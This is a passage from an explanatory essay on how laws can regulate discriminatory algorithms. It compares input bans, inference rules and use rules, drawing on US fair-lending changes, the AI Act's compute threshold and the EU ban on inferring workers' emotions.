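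The CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it had stopped using disparate impact in enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A manager's email asking for fewer minority borrowers would be such evidence. A model that never receives race will seldom produce any, so a bank that rejected everyone in the north would have much less to fear from the agency.

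The rule faces at least two lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor reported one in June (*Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

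The retreat is incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that the CFPB says the Fair Housing Act, unlike the credit law, allows effects-based tests. An applicant might therefore still challenge the postcode rule if the bank used it for mortgages, but have a much weaker case if the bank used it for car loans.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. Workers could still sue under the statute, but employers would lose federal advice on how to test their hiring methods. State rules on discriminatory effects, such as the one in Illinois, do not depend on these federal changes.

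### The case for banning inputs

After such a retreat, a rule against using race is attractive because nobody has to agree on a theory of unfair results to enforce it. A bank also knows before it lends whether its model takes race as an input. Under an outcome test, it may not know whether the regulator will compare all applicants or only those who would repay.

That clarity depends on how easily people can recognise the banned input. Race is a column in a table, so everyone can agree on whether it is there. A ban on a legal category such as "biometric data" can be as uncertain as an outcome test, since companies already disagree about whether that category includes transcripts.

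Input bans are also easy to inspect, as Meta's limits on targeting options show. But checking a tool's inputs establishes less than checking what it can do. An inspector who looked only for a gender field would have approved Facebook's Special Ad Audiences, although the tool could still build an almost entirely male or female audience.

The best argument for input bans is that they can prevent harm from collection itself. If an employer never records its employees' voices, nobody can steal the recordings, sell them or analyse them years later with better software. A rule on inferences or results does not protect against leaks, and banning a particular inference cannot undo a data broker's past sales of location records.

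However, many input bans do not prevent data collection. Under the EU's ban on inferring emotions, a call centre may still record every call. A ban can even lead to more collection. A car insurer that may not ask for a driver's sex might install a device that records every journey, which reveals far more about the driver than their sex would.

Supporters can also argue that a ban is useful even when proxies exist, because the proxies may be less accurate. Young British women's car insurance premiums rose after insurers could no longer use sex to set prices, which supports this argument. But the tests on dialogue from *Friends* do not, because the model did slightly better without the voice.

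A less accurate proxy also produces more mistakes about individuals. The postcode rule rejects 36 reliable applicants from the majority because of their neighbours. Software that wrongly labels a calm employee as angry does not usefully protect that employee's privacy, because the manager may still act on the label.

Bartlett and colleagues also argue that excluding inputs encourages firms to find better measures. In *Dothard*, for example, the Supreme Court told the prison that it could test strength directly. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues applied their test to credit scoring. A measure of the model's fit fell only from 0.108 to 0.1054, which suggests that a lender could drop the features that fail the test without losing much accuracy. But their test still allows features that measure the target fairly.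 A blanket ban doesn't guide firms toward better measures, and employers who could no longer ask about criminal records turned to race, which was a worse measure.

### Using an input as a warning sign

A law can use an input to decide which systems to scrutinize without treating the input as the whole problem, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. Article 51 imposes extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". Because these are hard to define or measure, it *presumes* that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

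Developers can estimate that number before training starts. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

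The two models might be almost equally capable, and a smaller one trained on better data might surpass both. To allow for this, the Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not pose the risks the rule is meant to address. It also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users or the kinds of input and output it handles.

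Lawmakers could treat proxies similarly. A credit law could presume that a model using postcodes discriminates, unless the bank shows that the postcode passes the Input Accountability Test. The regulator could still act against a bank that used school names instead, but it would have to prove the harm itself. Banks would know in advance which features need a justification, and they could not avoid the law by replacing one feature with another.

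### One workplace ban written three ways

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work shows how much depends on the wording. Leaving aside its medical and safety exceptions, lawmakers could write it in any of these ways:

- **Input rule:** An employer may not use AI to process employees' faces, voices or typing rhythm.
- **Inference rule:** An employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from any data.
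- **Use rule:** An employer may not base decisions about hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal on emotions that AI has inferred.

The table applies each version to four kinds of data, alongside the existing ban as the Commission reads it.

| Data | Input rule | Inference rule | Use rule | Existing ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam video | No AI processing of faces, even to blur the background of a call | No emotion scores | Scores allowed, but not in these decisions | No emotion scores |
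| Voice recordings | No AI processing, even to transcribe a call | No emotion scores | Scores allowed, but not in these decisions | No emotion scores |
| Transcripts | Emotion scores allowed, if a person typed the transcript | No emotion scores | Scores allowed, but not in these decisions | Emotion scores probably allowed |
| Typing | No AI processing of rhythm, but emotion scores from the words allowed | No emotion scores from rhythm or words | Scores allowed, but not in these decisions | No emotion scores from rhythm, but scores from the words allowed |

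Suppose a call centre scores its employees' chat messages for frustration every week, and a manager dismisses the person with the highest score. The input rule allows this, although it would forbid the same company from captioning a video call for a deaf employee. The inference rule is broken as soon as the software produces a score. The use rule is broken only when the manager acts on a score, so the company could legally score its employees for years before then.

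The inference rule protects employees best, but it also covers some harmless software. An email assistant that warns an employee that a draft sounds angry is inferring an emotion. Lawmakers could exempt tools that show the result only to the employee. They could also presume that an employer who runs AI on employees' voices is breaking the rule unless the employer shows that the AI only transcribes them. For text, where nearly every office program now includes a language model, the regulator would need evidence of the inference, such as a score on a dashboard or a request in a chat log.

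None of the three versions clearly covers the model that predicts who will resign and gives a lot of weight to angry wording. It produces no emotion score, and its maker may not know how it works. Comparing outcomes between groups would not help, because anger changes from day to day and no one records which employees are angry. An inspector could still rewrite the messages in a calmer tone and see whether the predictions change. If they do, lawmakers would have to decide whether giving weight to angry words counts as making an inference about the person who wrote them.
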